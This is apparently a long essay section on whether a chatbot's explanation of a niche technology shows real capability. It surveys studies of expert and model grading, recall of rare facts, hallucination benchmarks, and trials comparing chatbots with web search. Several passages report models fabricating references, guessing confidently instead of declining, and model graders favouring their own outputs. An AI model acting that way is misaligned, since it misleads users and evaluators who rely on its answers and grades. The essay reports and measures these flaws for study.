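Experts also miss errors. For *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to judge a model's answers about papers the scientists had written. Their knowledge helped. One expert saw that an answer had confused the sequence of tests on a microphone array, while a model developer reading the same answer noted only that it lacked detail. But when ten other scientists tried the task, they overlooked some subtle fabrications and citation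 errors until they had a checklist of 20 error types. Peskoff and Stewart's neuroscientist gave full marks for accuracy to an answer citing a journal article that neither she nor the researchers could find. An expert's approval is therefore better evidence for an explanation's main claims than for its references.

### Can a model do the grading?

If experts are scarce, a language model might grade the explanations. Four studies from 2026 compared model graders with experts, but on clinical answers or research ideas rather than explanations of a technology.

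Feng and colleagues had three models repeat the physicians' comparisons. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) compared research questions drawn from 50 published papers with questions that GPT-5.5 wrote from the same background reading. Two experts and two models judged which question in each pair was less obvious. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), scientists provided 25,139 sets of ratings of hypotheses that models had generated from puzzles in the scientists' own papers. In *InsightPro* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), three experts scored 72 AI-generated research ideas on six criteria.

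| Study | Agreement between experts | Agreement between models and experts |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Kappa of 0.09 to 0.38 | Rank correlation of −0.20 to 0.47 |
| Sinhahajari and colleagues | Same verdict in 60% of cases | Same verdict in 22% to 40% of cases |
| Bao and colleagues | Same preference in 61% of pairs (reviewers of conference papers) | Correlation of at most 0.35 |
| Liu and colleagues | Correlation of 0.57 | Correlation of 0.43 (weakest model) to 0.59 (GPT-6 Astra) |

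The studies used different measures, so you can compare their figures only roughly, and mainly within a row. A correlation of 1 means that two graders' scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

The models that Sinhahajari and colleagues used as judges strongly favoured AI-written questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred GPT-5.5's question in 82% of cases, while the two experts preferred the published paper's question in 78% and 56%. A model and an expert would have agreed by chance in roughly 19% to 36% of cases, depending on the pair, given how often each judge chose each verdict. Actual agreement was only two to four percentage points higher. The experts agreed with each other in only 60% of cases, compared with about 49% expected by chance.

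The model graders had other biases too. In Bao and colleagues' study, the models rated almost every hypothesis as fairly good, whereas scientists marked weak ones harshly. In Feng and colleagues' study, GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers. The models in that study generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best, but not about the order of the rest. With only four systems to rank, a single swap could change the correlation considerably.

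Liu and colleagues obtained a much better result with GPT-6 Astra, which agreed with the experts about as closely as they agreed with one another. Weaker models agreed less, so the strength of the grader may explain part of the contrast with Bao and colleagues, who used older models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1. But the study was small, with three experts and 72 ideas, and GPT-6 Astra had also generated the ideas it was grading. A model that gave every idea one point too many could also still correlate perfectly with the experts, so correlation does not reveal leniency, which matters to anyone deciding whether an explanation is good enough.

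Training on expert judgements can help. Bao and colleagues trained a fairly small model on their scientists' ratings. In biology, it correctly predicted 69% of the time which of two hypotheses a scientist would find more novel. But their method required thousands of ratings, which a field with a few dozen specialists could hardly provide.

Explanations may be easier for a model to grade than research ideas, because it can check many of an explanation's claims against documents. But when the technology is niche, the grader may have been trained on the same few documents as the model that wrote the explanation, so it could make the same mistakes.

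### Mistakes in the answer key

Experts can also write questions and correct answers in advance, so that a computer can do the marking. This saves time, but any errors in the answer key make the scores less accurate. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult questions written by specialists. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research tools, later checked the biology and chemistry questions and found that about 29% had answers that were incorrect or misleading in light of published research, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The benchmark's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answers fully.

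The benchmark's makers then did their own check and estimated an error rate of 18% on a health-focused subset. If 18% of the answers in a key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 82%, and a model that makes the same mistake as the key will get credit for it. *HLE-Verified* (2026) provides a corrected version of the benchmark, but some questions remain in dispute.

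Such errors can make models look worse than they are, because a reader would blame the model unless someone checked the cause. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, experts examined the supposed errors of three models on six benchmarks and decided whether the benchmark, the grader or the model was at fault.

Asking experts to write out their reasoning catches some mistakes early. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) required contributors to write full solutions to their own questions, and several found errors while doing so. Contributors found other errors when they read one another's questions. Many also revised their questions, and sometimes their answers, after seeing the models' replies. A disagreement between an expert and a model is therefore a reason to check both, but on a niche technology there may be no second expert to do it.

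## Is the model working something out or restating its sources?

An expert can confirm that an explanation is correct, but the model may have restated it from a document in its training data. People who run the informal test tend to assume this is unlikely when few people understand the technology.

That assumption wrongly equates the number of people who understand a technology with the amount written about it. A system with only 200 specialists may have a white paper, a manual and an encyclopedia article that explain it to newcomers. Everyone in a hospital's radiology department may know which scanner needs restarting on Monday mornings, though nobody has written it down. A language model could probably explain the obscure system well but could only guess which scanner needs restarting.

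### How recall depends on the training data

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues measured how a model's accuracy on trivia questions varies with the number of relevant documents in its training data. For each question, they counted the documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

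Rare questions might be harder, so the researchers also looked at human answers. People who could read the relevant background text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. The researchers then deleted about 30% of the training data, consisting of the documents relevant to a sample of questions, and trained a new model on the rest. On questions that originally had many relevant documents, the new model did much worse than one trained on all the data, which suggests that those documents had caused the better performance.

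Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, found a similar pattern using Wikipedia page views to measure popularity. Their benchmark, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions. On the 4,000 about the least popular subjects, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 15% and the much larger GPT-3 scored only 19%. Kandpal and colleagues saw steadier gains from size, but if their trend held, a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters, over five million times as many as BLOOM, to match people on rare questions.

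Those forecasts now look too pessimistic, although rare facts are still a weakness. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and scored whether the references were real, accurate and relevant. They fitted this formula to the results of 16 of the models:

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The fitted values of α and β were 1.48 and 0.46, so making a model ten times larger offsets a more than thousandfold drop in the number of works. The formula accounted for 60% of the variation in quality, so other things, such as how developers choose their data, also matter.

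Across all 24 topics, the scores of the best model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, had almost no correlation with the number of works on the topic, because most of its references were right whatever the topic. Comparing only two of the topics exaggerates the effect of having fewer works. The model scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 30 times as many parameters to score 0.90 on the school dropout topic.

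A model can also store a fact and still fail to produce it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the club where Oasis played their first gig. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the article up to the point where the fact appeared and asked it to continue, or to answer a question about what came next. They also asked about the fact without the article, in several wordings and in both directions, such as where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at that club.

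GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall about a quarter to a third when they had to answer without reasoning first. Gemini 3 Pro had stored nearly as many of the facts from obscure articles as from popular ones (94.5% against 99.5%), but it recalled far fewer of those it had stored (63.3% against 84.6%). If a niche technology has a Wikipedia article, a leading model has probably stored much of the article's content. The model may also recall that content more easily when asked to explain the technology than when asked a specific question, because a request for an explanation resembles the article's opening.

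Outside Wikipedia, the gaps are larger. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) tested five fairly small open models, with at most 120 billion parameters, on 791,060 obscure facts in Arabic and English. Each model failed on 67% to 93% of them in each language. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) included stronger models and checked whether they could give every verified answer to an obscure question. The three strongest nearly always gave at least one, but no model gave them all for more than about 52% of the questions. An explanation from such a model may therefore be accurate but leave out much of what is known, as the cuprate physicists found.

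A chatbot that searches the web may explain a technology well by paraphrasing a page it has just retrieved, even if it had stored nothing about the technology. In Mallen and colleagues' experiments, a small model given a relevant Wikipedia passage beat GPT-3 without one on the least popular subjects.

### Tracing an answer to its sources

If the training data is public, researchers can look for the sources directly. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that matches a model's output against trillions of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. The tool uses a suffix array, an index that sorts every position in the training text by the words that follow it, as a dictionary sorts its entries, so it can find a phrase without reading the whole text. For each word of the answer, it finds the longest run of words starting there that also occurs in the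 training data. It then discards any run that lies inside a longer one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a short biography of Celine Dion, in which the tool matched phrases such as "Born on March 30, 1968, in".

The tool finds only exact matches, so it misses a good paraphrase. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on computer code with renamed variables and functions. Each changed name interrupted a match, and the tool was poor at finding the source of passages longer than 15 tokens. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used it on a model's answers to moral questions and found little overlap with the training text. Of the words that did match, 86% were in the model's reasoning and only about 1% in its final decision. The model evidently hadn't copied its answers wholesale, but it could still have reworded arguments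 from its training data. A freshly worded explanation of DICOM could also be a paraphrase of the training data.

Another approach is to estimate which documents most affected an answer, whether or not the wording matches. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) did this for two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using a sample of 2.5 billion training tokens. When the models answered factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and these documents were mostly different for each question. When the models solved simple mathematical problems, the most influential documents often demonstrated a method, for example with a formula or code, but usually contained neither the answer nor the intermediate steps. The same document also tended to influence the answers to many problems of the same type.

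The models therefore seem to have done more than look up answers when they solved the problems. The sample covered only part of the training data, so some answers may have been elsewhere in it, but the sample did contain many answers to the factual questions. Explaining a niche technology probably involves both recall and reasoning. A model has to recall that Brainfuck's `.` command prints a character, because nothing else about the language implies it, but it could work out what a new program prints by applying the rules.

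### What models do when their knowledge runs out

A model that lacks a fact can say so or guess. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures how often models guess. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its benchmark, which originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The researchers wanted questions that only an expert could answer, such as the heating value of coke made from bituminous coal, and took the answers from authoritative publications. Models answer without web access, and their instructions tell them that declining is better than being wrong. The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model could not answer correctly on which it guessed:

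hallucination rate = incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + partly correct answers + questions declined)

In October 2026, the company replaced the benchmark with a 3,000-question version without questions that had become too easy. The table gives results on this version from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

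| Model | Effort setting | Date of report | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 17 November 2026 | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 28 October 2026 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 28 October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 28 October 2026 | 4% |

The calculation leaves out the questions a model got right, so a rate of 50% does not mean that half of its answers are wrong. The published scores imply that out of 100 questions, Claude Opus 5.5 gets about 65 right and 17 wrong, and declines or only partly answers the rest. Gemini 4 Carbon gets 58 right and about 5 wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 therefore gets more questions right, but its definite answers are wrong about one time in five, compared with one in 14 for Gemini 4 Carbon.

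A model can hallucinate at a high rate and still be very capable overall. When Artificial Analysis published the 59% figure, GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second among all models in its overall index and second in accuracy on this benchmark. Gemini 4 Carbon had a low rate and ranked first overall when it came out, so not all strong models guess freely. Jackson and colleagues found in 2025 that overall ability did not reliably predict a low rate.

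The rate can also change quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. This suggests that a model's tendency to guess depends heavily on how developers train it to handle uncertainty, not only on its factual knowledge.

In the informal test, a confident tone is therefore weak evidence that the model knows the technology. The benchmark may understate the problem, since few people tell a chatbot to decline if it is unsure. But each benchmark question requires one exact fact, while a model explaining a technology can often leave out a detail it does not know. A chatbot that can search may also find the fact.

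The guesses look different in weak and strong models. In Smith and colleagues' study, eight of the nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, were the same book with different publication years, which anyone reading the list would notice. Larger models more often named a real paper but got a detail wrong, such as the year or a co-author. A reader who searched for the paper would find it and might conclude that the model was reliable.

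### Three ways to separate restating from working out

A tester can give the model documentation for a technology that appeared after its training data ends. The model can't have learned anyone's explanation of that technology, so anything correct it says beyond the documentation comes from reasoning or from knowledge of similar technologies. If a new medical image format closely resembles DICOM, for example, the model could adapt an existing explanation of DICOM instead of working one out.

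Kandpal and colleagues did something similar with older facts. They gave the GPT-Neo family of open models the 300-word Wikipedia passage that contained each answer. Accuracy rose sharply, especially on rare facts, and the models now did better on rare questions than on common ones, as people had. Rarity evidently stops being an obstacle once the model has the text. But the models only had to find the answer in the passage. A test of more than reading has to ask something that the documentation does not spell out. Sharma and Chopra's benchmark does this by supplying a programming language's documentation and asking for a program, although its languages are old ones with little published code.

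Another control is to ask about a technology that does not exist, such as "DICOM's three-phase lattice handshake". Ideally, the model says it knows of no such thing, and perhaps asks where the questioner came across it. If it instead gives a clear account of the three phases, it can write a satisfying explanation without knowledge of the subject. This gives the tester a rough idea of how often an incapable model would still please the listener. A model that declines passes a useful check, but it may still be wrong about technologies that do exist.

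Models seem to decline rarely when nobody invites them to. Smith and colleagues made 912 requests for references, some on topics with fewer than 50 scholarly works, and recorded only one refusal. Many of the lists contained references that did not exist. The instructions asked for exactly ten references with no commentary, which left the models little room to express doubt. The much lower guessing rates of the two Gemini models on AA-Omniscience show that models can often decline when their instructions allow it. However, every question in that benchmark has a real answer, so a model can do well on it and still fail to recognise a false premise.

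The most direct control is a question whose answer is unlikely to appear in any source but follows from how the technology works. For example, the tester could ask what the second cell would hold after the loop in the earlier program, `++++++[>++++++++<-]>.`, if Brainfuck's `-` command subtracted 2 instead of 1. The first cell would go from 6 to 4, 2 and 0, so the loop would run three times and leave 24 in the second cell. A model that was repeating a familiar walkthrough would probably give 48. The tester could then ask what would happen if the program started with five plus signs. The first cell would go from 5 to 3 to 1 and then, in the usual version where counting below 0 wraps round to 255, continue through the odd numbers without ever reaching 0, so the loop would never end.

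Testing whether a model can work something out requires a question that reasoning can settle. Calderon and colleagues found that letting the leading models reason before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, but only 5% to 20% of the facts they had not stored. *Ignorance Is Shared* found that when models did not know a fact, a higher effort setting mostly made them take longer to reach a wrong answer. A model can't work out where Oasis first played, for example. Failing on such a question shows a gap in the model's knowledge, but it is little evidence of whether the model can work out the consequences of a rule. The mathematical problems in *Procedural Knowledge* are better evidence of that, because the models could solve them with a method they had seen applied to other problems.

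### What restating is worth

Human experts also learn most of what they know from sources. A hospital engineer who explains DICOM to a colleague has probably read the standard, a textbook and some manuals, and nobody thinks less of the explanation for that. The engineer still has to choose what the colleague needs and put it in a sensible order, and a model that restates its sources well has to do the same. Combining two documents that use different terms for the same thing also takes some understanding of both.

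Reliable recall on a large scale is itself a capability. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly without looking anything up. No human expert would come close across so many fields. Jackson and colleagues add that stored knowledge helps a model use a search engine well, for example by letting it recognise what an acronym stands for.

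Larger models remember more obscure facts, so *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses recall of such facts to estimate how many parameters a model has when its developer has not disclosed the number. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, the largest Qwen3.5 model failed to give any verified answer to 8.5% of the questions, while the smallest failed on 81%. Someone who gets a correct answer about an obscure technology has therefore learned something about the model, since a very small one would often have failed. But a person who asks about a technology because they have never heard of it lacks both the large set of questions and the known answers that these studies used to test each model.

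## What does a chatbot add to a web search?

In 2023 Dan Maloney wanted to 3D-print a latch, and he asked ChatGPT to design it in OpenSCAD, an obscure programming language for describing solid objects. The code contained syntax errors, but it gave him enough of a start that he learned the basics in an hour and finished the job. He decided the chatbot was worse than an expert but better than nothing. In response, Hackaday objected to comparing a chatbot with nothing. Typing "openscad tutorial" into a search engine brings up several good guides by people who know the language, and ChatGPT had probably learned OpenSCAD from the same guides.

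Some readers disagreed in the comments. One pointed out that you can't ask a tutorial a question or get it to criticise your code. Another thought a tutorial would also have taken Maloney at least an hour, and that he would then still have had to make the part.

A chatbot might therefore beat a search engine by finding the material faster, by explaining it at the reader's level, or by answering follow-up questions that no page answers. Some of these gains are better evidence of capability than others. Finding a page quickly takes little more than a good search tool, and simplifying it takes skill with language. A model has to apply what it knows about DICOM to answer a new question about why one hospital's archive rejects another's scans.

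The comparison has changed since 2023, because many chatbots now search the web before they answer, and Google often puts an AI-written summary above its links. In *Learning by Chatting?*, Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026) had to ask participants to add "-ai" to every query to remove the summary and get a conventional search. Chatbots and search engines now often use the same pages, so poor pages limit both, as the cuprate physicists saw when web-searching chatbots relied on popular articles.

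### Questions that defeat a search engine

Some questions are very hard to answer by searching. In 2023 David Rein and seven colleagues published GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), a set of 448 multiple-choice questions. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the questions to be hard to look up, and the researchers tested this on people. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled non-experts got only 34% right, even though they could use the whole web and spent an average of over 30 minutes on each question. People who had a PhD in the relevant field, or were studying for one, got 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised in retrospect.

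Each question has four options, so guessing alone would score 25%. If people know the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guess the rest at random, then:

score = k + (1 − k) / 4

By this formula, the non-experts knew or found about 12% of the answers and the experts about 53%. These figures are rough because people can often rule out an option or two, but web access clearly did not bring the non-experts up to the experts' level.

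The best model at the time, GPT-4, scored 39%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that leading models passed the experts within about a year. By October 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 96.3% on a subset called Diamond, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. Epoch AI calls GPQA "clearly saturated". Diamond consists of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Artificial Analysis prints the 65% and 34% beside the models' Diamond scores, but those figures describe the larger set. Experts will have done better on Diamond, and non-experts worse, because of how the researchers chose its questions.

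Leading models can therefore answer scientific questions that a clever outsider could not answer with a search engine. This is good evidence that they know, or can work out, much more than a quick search would turn up. But asking a model to explain DICOM does not test this, because a search engine handles that request well, and GPQA's writers had to avoid such questions. GPQA also gives the model a complete question in a specialist's words, with the right answer among the options, whereas someone curious about a niche technology has to work out what to ask.

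### Time saved

The evidence that a chatbot improves on a search engine is mixed. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), participants who used a search tool based on a language model finished their tasks faster than those who used ordinary search. Their decisions were about as accurate as those of the other group when the tool was right, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong.

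In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,147 British people to research political topics with a chatbot or a search engine. Chatbot users took 17.9 minutes on average, compared with 19.8 for search users. But in *Search or Chat?*, Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues (2026) found that chatbot users spent longer. Their 194 participants researched debates such as whether to ban bottled water and could stop any time after one query, so the extra time may reflect interest rather than difficulty.

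A chatbot may save more time on a niche technology, because newcomers often don't know which terms to search for. *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* describes a hybrid method that would suit them, in which the user asks a chatbot to clarify the problem and suggest keywords, then checks the facts with a search engine.

### Reading a summary or following links

A faster answer is less valuable if people learn less from it. Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, reported seven experiments with 10,462 participants in total. People who learned about a topic from a language model came away with shallower knowledge than those who used a web search. In some of the tests, the researchers gave both groups identical facts, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy —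 but it’s shallow*. Omissions by the model therefore cannot be the only reason for the difference.

Participants also wrote advice for a friend from what they had learned. infoDOCKET (2025) reports that 1,501 evaluators, who did not know how the writers had done their research, found the advice written after chatbot use less helpful, informative and trustworthy than advice written after a web search. In an article from his university, NMSU, Yun attributed the difference to the effort of searching, which requires people to pose queries, compare sources and combine what they find. But advice to a friend measures knowledge only indirectly. The chatbot users were less invested in the task, so they may have known more than they wrote.

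Trials that measured knowledge more directly have mostly found little difference between chatbots and search. Luettgau and colleagues asked people how far they agreed with true and false statements before and after they researched a topic. Chatbot and search users improved by almost the same amount. Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, also found that people learned similar amounts with ChatGPT and Google in two nationally representative American samples, although ChatGPT users better understood the material they had researched. Yu and colleagues counted the new arguments people could give afterwards and scored their reasoning, and found no significant difference in either. But most people have already heard arguments about bottled water and school uniforms, so they may have had little left to learn.

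Luettgau and colleagues conclude that chatbots and search increase knowledge to the same extent, a stronger claim than their data support. They decided in advance to treat effects of up to 0.05 in either direction as negligible. They estimated the difference at 0.02, with a plausible range of −0.09 to 0.13. The estimated effect of doing the research at all was 0.26, so the chatbots may have made a modest difference that the trial could not detect.

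Mittal and colleagues had participants spend at least ten minutes a day for eight days learning about nutrition and meal planning with ChatGPT or Google. The ChatGPT group did worse on average in a test afterwards, especially on questions that required them to apply or evaluate what they had learned. The difference in total scores narrowly missed statistical significance. The participants' diaries suggest that the ChatGPT group did worse partly because ChatGPT tended to offer ready-made solutions rather than the principles behind them, and because people let it choose much of the information. Someone who asks a chatbot about DICOM might similarly get a command that converts a file and never learn what the file contains.

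### Where chatbots teach better

One chatbot has also outperformed a traditional voter guide. Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave Californian voters either a digital guide or BallotBot, a chatbot with access to official voter-guide information about the referendums of November 2024. BallotBot's users answered in-depth questions better and were less overconfident. Since the chatbot relied on official guide material, the improvement probably came from how people reached the information rather than from anything extra the model knew. The study did not compare the chatbot with the whole web.

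A chatbot may help partly by putting material at the reader's level. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), users of another voting chatbot appreciated that it made complex terms less of an obstacle and required less prior knowledge. They also reported learning more about politics, but that is only their own impression.

The evidence from education is fairly positive too. *The calculator analogy* summarises four meta-analyses from 2025, which tended to find moderate to large gains in achievement and knowledge. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* pooled 12 trials of personalised learning aids based on language models, with 955 participants. Knowledge rose by an average of 0.53 standard deviations, a substantial gain. But the results varied so widely that a new trial could plausibly find anything from a loss of 0.81 to a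 gain of 1.88, and the review rates this evidence as very low certainty. Students on a course also have a syllabus and teachers, unlike a curious person asking a chatbot about DICOM.

### Learning a little-known library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied people in a situation closer to that of someone new to a niche technology. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a relatively little-known library (a collection of reusable code) for writing Python programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks as fast as they could. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o. The other half had documentation and web search, according to The Decoder. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

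All the programmers with the assistant finished the second task, while four of the 26 without it did not. The assistant saved no significant time on average, partly because some people spent many minutes writing questions. Its users scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, about 15% of the marks, although the paper gives 17%. The gap was widest on debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the group without the assistant met more errors and fixed them without help.

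Quiz scores seem to have depended heavily on how people used the assistant. The seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65%, about the same as the group without the assistant. The four who had it write all their code averaged 39%, and the four who repeatedly asked it to debug or check their code averaged 24%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the stronger learners may simply have asked better questions. Still, the results suggest that asking a chatbot to explain an unfamiliar technology can work about as well as reading the documentation.

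GPT-4o could write correct code for both tasks whenever asked, so its users' low scores do not show that it lacked the knowledge. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a similar pattern across controlled experiments, in which AI help can improve people's immediate performance but leave their unaided performance unchanged or worse.

### What gets lost between the model and the user

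*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured both what models could do alone and what people achieved with them. Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as a young man with a sudden severe headache. The researchers asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine themselves in these situations, name conditions that might explain the symptoms, and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three models, while the control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

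The table shows how often at least one relevant condition came up at each stage.

| Model | Model alone, given the full scenario | Mentioned by the model in conversation with a user | Named in the user's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | Under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | Under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | Under 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people using the models. The two groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do next. The models alone chose the right course of action in only 56.3% of cases, so there was less knowledge on that question that could be lost when people used them.

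Some of the loss happened because users left out important details. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message described the situation only partly. In seven of those, the user supplied more symptoms later. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

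More was lost when users chose among the models' suggestions. The models proposed an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were relevant. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they were barely better than chance at picking out the relevant suggestions. Lay people also judged medical answers poorly in the earlier experiments. Command R+ did worst of the models when tested alone but mentioned a relevant condition most often in conversation, although the differences between models in conversation were small enough to be chance.

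The participants only imagined having their symptoms, and real patients might describe theirs more fully. The models are also old by 2026 standards, and newer ones might ask better questions. But even experts do not necessarily benefit from a model's abilities. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) describes a trial in which 50 physicians did not reason significantly better about diagnoses with a language model than with conventional resources, although the model did well alone.

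Practical work can add further obstacles. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of biology tasks over eight weeks. Of these, 77 could use leading models as well as the internet, and 76 had the internet only. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the main sequence, which was not a significant difference. With so few successes, the trial could not rule out a large effect in either direction. The plausible range for the success rate with models ran from about a quarter of the internet-only group's rate to more than two and a half times that rate.

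### What a difference from the baseline measures

These trials compare people using a chatbot with similar people using a search engine. The difference in their results depends on what users ask, what the model replies, how the interface presents the reply, and what users do with it. A model can contain almost all the relevant knowledge and still add nothing, as in Bean and colleagues' study. A weaker model may help a lot if it has the right documents and its users ask good questions.

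A null result therefore does not show that the model lacks knowledge. The answer may have been so easy to look up that a search engine did just as well. Users may have failed to get the knowledge out of the model, or they may have got it and ignored it. The trial may also have been too small to detect a real benefit. Only a separate test of the model can distinguish a lack of knowledge from these other causes.

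A positive result is also ambiguous. If a chatbot explains DICOM in two minutes and a search takes twenty, the chatbot saves the user eighteen minutes, but a simple tool that found and shortened the right page might save as much time. A correct answer to a question the user could not settle by reading the available pages would be better evidence of capability.

Testing a model alone does not show how much it will help people. Bean and colleagues found little correlation between models' scores on medical exam questions and how well people did using those models. When they replaced the human participants with language models playing patients, the models being tested did better than they had with real people, and the two sets of results were only weakly correlated.

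## What is the best case for treating explanation as evidence of understanding?

Teachers have long tested understanding by asking students to explain their answers, because a student can memorise an answer without knowing why it is correct. A good explanation suggests that the student knows a general principle and could apply it to other questions. If that also holds for chatbots, a correct explanation could be good evidence of capability, even though lay readers are poor at judging whether an explanation is correct.

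### Understanding as a set of abilities

The philosopher Alison Hills argues that a person who understands why something is so must be able to use the reason, not just know it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* lists the six abilities that she thinks this requires. Take the earlier Brainfuck program, `++++++[>++++++++<-]>.`, whose loop makes 48, the code for "0". Someone who understands why it prints "0" can:

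1. follow another person's explanation of why it does
2. explain why in their own words
3. work out from what the loop does that the program prints "0"
4. work out what a changed program does (with seven plus signs at the start, it prints "8", whose code is 56)
5. give the right reason when told that the original program prints "0"
6. give the right reason when told that the changed program prints "8".

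For Hills, explaining is part of understanding. But a single explanation shows at most the second and fifth abilities, and someone could produce it from memory. Hills allows that people can have these abilities to different degrees, and that some cases may also require other abilities.

Philosophers disagree about how central such abilities are. Kareem Khalifa treats knowing a good and correct explanation as the ideal, and measures understanding by how closely someone approaches the benefits of that knowledge. His view supports the informal test more than Hills's does. De Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues (2026) put more emphasis on use, arguing in *Scientific understanding across disciplines* that scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a theory they can work with. One sign of this is that they can see the theory's characteristic consequences without calculating exactly.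 A Brainfuck programmer does something similar when they notice that the loop would never end without its `-` command.

These accounts do not rely on the listener's feeling that everything has become clear. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), De Regt has argued that this feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding.

Some direct evidence indicates that language models have abilities of the kind Hills describes. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, was asked for the capital of the state where Dallas is located, it first activated an internal representation of Texas and then combined it with the fact that the capital of Texas is Austin. When researchers replaced the representation of Texas with one of California, the answer changed to Sacramento. In *Mechanistic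 Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that such research makes it "increasingly untenable" to see models as mere imitators. They add that models differ from people in using many dissimilar mechanisms in parallel. These findings show that a model can do more than repeat its sources, but not that it did so in a particular explanation.

### A definition that can be tested

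Hills's list does not say how many changed cases a person must handle, or how well. Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, offer a definition precise enough to test, based entirely on how well a person or machine answers questions. They describe a domain by its questions, how likely each is to come up, the possible answers, and a rule that scores each answer from 0 to 1. They call an answer that scores 0 "ridiculous". A system understands the domain if it meets two conditions:

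- Its average score is at least as high as a pass mark, such as 0.7.
- Its probability of giving a ridiculous answer is negligible, for example below 0.001.

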